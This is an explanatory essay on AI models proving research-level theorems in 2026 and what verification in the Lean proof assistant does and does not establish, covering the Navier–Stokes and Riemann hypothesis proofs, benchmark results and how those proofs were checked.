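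Results on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) are similar. It has 100 private problems, mostly from graduate textbooks and exams, and is not the prose benchmark of the same name that Qu and colleagues used. Models have 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean and submit one proof. By the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had proved all 100, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had proved 99. The specialised system AlephProver also proved all 100, but it cost $9.35 per problem, compared with $0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Aristotle proved 86.

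The gap that Jiang and colleagues measured has therefore largely closed for the strongest models. Nobody seems to have graded these models' prose on the same problems, so the gap's exact size today is unknown. The test conditions also differ, because the models in the FATE study never received Lean's error messages, while GPT-5.6 Sol could keep correcting its proofs, at about $38 per problem.

Models prove many more problems when they get feedback. On *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in applied mathematics, GPT-5.4 proved 11.7% of the problems in 32 separate attempts and 44.0% when it could use Lean's error messages and other tools. *ProofGap* (2026) tested models on single steps from prose solutions and on the complete exercises. With eight attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 87.9% of the steps but only 21.4% of the exercises. Even the weakest general model proved 65.0% of the steps, while the best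 specialised prover managed 39.6%. The general models were therefore better at Lean than the specialised provers in that test, but long proofs remain difficult without a chance to make corrections.

Improving a prover doesn't correct errors in the statements it is given. While working through a public collection of Lean conjectures, h1 disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians have known the conjecture to be true since the 2000s, but whoever wrote the Lean version had left out a hypothesis.

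Some evidence suggests that models learned to reason from prose and then needed only some practice with Lean's notation. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved Putnam problems in Rocq, and argues that a general model's mathematical reasoning is largely independent of the proof language, unlike that of a prover trained heavily on Lean. The history of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also fits this view. But general models may have been trained on formal proofs as well as prose. Nvidia included hundreds of thousands of Lean proofs in the training of one such model, and others may have done the same, but the leading developers don't publish how much formal material they use.

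## The research proofs of 2026 and the part Lean played

In the autumn of 2026, general models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove, and the most famous of these proofs came with Lean code. The published accounts mostly describe a model finding an argument first and the Lean version coming later, though the headlines made it easy to think that the models had reasoned in Lean.

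### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours of search, 17 hours of Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the flow of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. On 1 September the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. About 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then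 moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to share each group's best ideas with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof 88 hours after the search began.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. So the formalisation was a separate job, and a weaker model could do it. Lean may still have been used in the search, because the agents could run code and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them ran Lean. But the first Lean work mentioned in OpenAI's account came after the proof was finished.

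The Lean version made a big difference to how people received the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been working on related fluid problems for almost a year with the help of AI models. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that they had Lean-verified proofs too.

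### When the Lean proof differs from the prose

OpenAI published its proof in both prose and Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that Lean's check of the formal proof does not also verify the prose version.

They begin with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately bad proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the right factorisation. A proof of that kind might look like this:

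```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` expands both sides of an equation and compares them, so it would have rejected the wrong factorisation. The model had to correct the mistake before Lean would accept the proof, so Lean's acceptance of the corrected proof is no evidence that the original argument was right.

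The same can happen with a research paper. A model translating a proof into Lean revises its code until Lean accepts it. This procedure does not reward the model for following the original, and if the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof differs from the paper. One is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a function of two periodic variables. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper, but m + 5 in Lean.

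The paper counts derivatives by writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Because F has m + 4 derivatives, the size of these waves shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Solving for φ removes one power of 1 + |k| from the denominator, and taking m derivatives removes m more, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum of these terms over all pairs k is finite, as it would be for any power above 2. The Lean proof relies on a general lemma that leaves a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs F to have one more derivative.

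The other departure is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses only a simpler version of that theorem, which is easy to prove directly, and gets a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong. Lean verified the whole proof with the weaker estimates, so the theorem evidently doesn't need the extra derivative. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma with four derivatives can't rely on Lean to have checked that version. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the prose needs the same refereeing as any other paper, which seems right.

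Their theoretical argument is less troubling in practice. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No program can do this in every case. But people often prove that particular programs stop, and most sentences in most papers are not worst cases.

Their tests also suggest a partial remedy. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the paper with the Lean code, it found each of the two mismatches in about three minutes. They had told it which estimate to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation, so it might miss more when searching a whole paper without hints. A model used this way is also a learned grader, which can overlook errors.

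### What a Lean check establishes

Even for the theorem alone, "checked in Lean" can mean several things. In the November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if a model wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the prose statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

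The first question can be hard to answer. Axiom Math has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Checking the statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof counts as evidence because a slip in such a complicated list would often make the theorem false, and therefore impossible to prove.

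Answering the second question can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He then compiled the code on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question is necessary because Lean lets people add their own axioms. The following code compiles, but it proves nothing:

```lean
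axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

Someone could hide a line like the first one among millions of others, or change a definition so that a familiar name no longer has its usual meaning. Lean's documentation describes a tool called Comparator that guards against both. The user writes a short file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator checks that the long file proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. It can also run the proof through a second, independently written kernel, which helps with the fourth question because the two kernels are unlikely to have the same bug.

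Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic on which Lean is built. Werner also translated a version of that logic into set theory, with added assumptions about very large sets. Mathematicians who use Lean therefore don't have to trust foundations very different from the ones they already use.

A proof that passes all four tests is about as certain as mathematics gets. The tests don't concern how anyone found the proof, and a proof can pass them even if no person understands it.

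### The 722 papers of October

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most of these proofs needed far less than the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

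Leech and colleagues put the share of papers with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Buzzard counted about 45% with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalisations were incomplete. By these counts, roughly 250 of the 722 papers had their main theorem in Lean.

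OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Lean catches this sort of mistake, but three papers are weak evidence that the formalised ones are more reliable. If three of the 722 had failed at random, there would have been about a one-in-six chance that none of them had Lean code, and if the three share the same error, they amount to a single failure. Leech and colleagues also count 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The number of those with Lean code would be more informative.

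Mistakes in unformalised papers can spread to other papers, because some of the results in the release depend on others. One 62-page paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

The result on the zeta function is better supported. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and a 199-page paper proves that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI also published a Lean proof. Its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean.

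The release also gives some indication of when Lean was used. OpenAI promised to add more formalisations "as we obtain them", so for many of the papers it had a finished prose proof but no finished Lean proof. The model may still have used Lean during the search. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how the model worked on the rest.

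### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is much stronger than the result with 7/8. It is the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, along with proofs of the same claim for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

He published it only in Lean, as 175,187 files with no comments. It runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

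#### How the ideas arose

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The method builds a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point of the curve. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes M times at each point, there can be at most about d/M points.

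Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. This led them to chains of *theta lifts*, a standard operation that turns a highly symmetric function on one group into another on a different group. Each lift stands in for vanishing one more time. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

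These are analogies between branches of mathematics, and the account mentions Lean only as the form of the finished argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there is also a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. So the search for the proof was not done entirely in Lean, although the published proof is written entirely in it.

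Whether Lean guided part of the search is less clear. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related argument, to 16 November, four days before he published the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, for which a proof was already known. At that speed, 17 million lines would take about two weeks. Unless Claude worked much faster this time, it was probably writing Lean while parts of the argument were still changing, and Lean's error messages may have helped correct them.

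The order of events was clearer for an earlier result about the zeta function's zeros. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague checked them while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

#### Who checked it

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. It goes through Buzzard's four questions:

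| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
| --- | --- |
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a definition, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed this, using a separate file that imports only Mathlib. |
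| Does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. |

Two of the independent checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems they depend on.

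No referee could have done this for a prose proof of 250,000 pages. Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which ran to 940 pages, appeared on the same day. An expert had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, people using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Models are evidently good at finding faults in long prose proofs, but few mathematicians would have accepted this one just because models had found none.

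#### From Lean back to prose

Torres points out that the objection by Bastounis and colleagues doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, because there is no published prose that could differ from the Lean code. It will apply once people write some. Rubinstein has begun a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. For now, readers have to rely on the Lean code for those claims, and someone will eventually have to check that the prose and the code agree.

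On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves exactly the same theorems and passed Comparator's strictest mode, which runs six kernels. Most of the first version was evidently unnecessary, but Lean does not check for that.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from 20 November by how well people have digested them. The first is a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force. The second is a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster of the same for Navier–Stokes, and it improves on OpenAI's result. Its strategy is clear, but the paper still needs to be written up properly.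 The Riemann proof comes last. All three have Lean proofs, so they are about equally certain, but mathematicians can learn far more from the first than from the last.

### What the companies say about training

These cases are strong evidence that Lean is valuable for checking finished work. They are much weaker evidence about training, because the order in which a model tackles one problem doesn't show how it learned to reason. A model could train on millions of Lean proofs and then solve a research problem in prose. Supporters of formal training hope for this kind of transfer, but from the outside it would look the same as success through prose alone.

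OpenAI's two announcements don't mention Lean in connection with training. The first discloses only that the new model began training on 28 August and was still training when the proof appeared. Alpöge's account covers the mathematics, not how Anthropic trained Claude, and Tao describes the model he used as an internal one, so public documentation might not apply to it. Neither company seems to have said publicly how much Lean these models were trained on, or whether a proof assistant supplied any of their rewards. Google also left open whether its 2025 olympiad model had trained on Lean.

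We can't tell from the models' fluency in Lean whether formal proofs taught them to reason. GPT-6 Astra could have become fluent through extensive reinforcement learning with Lean, or through training on a modest amount of Lean and a great deal of other code.

Even people whose work may have entered the training data can't find out whether it did. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster, who had put all the drafts of his fluid project into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. The company has since said that its researchers and agents did not see the work before its release. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but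 that it can't rule this out.
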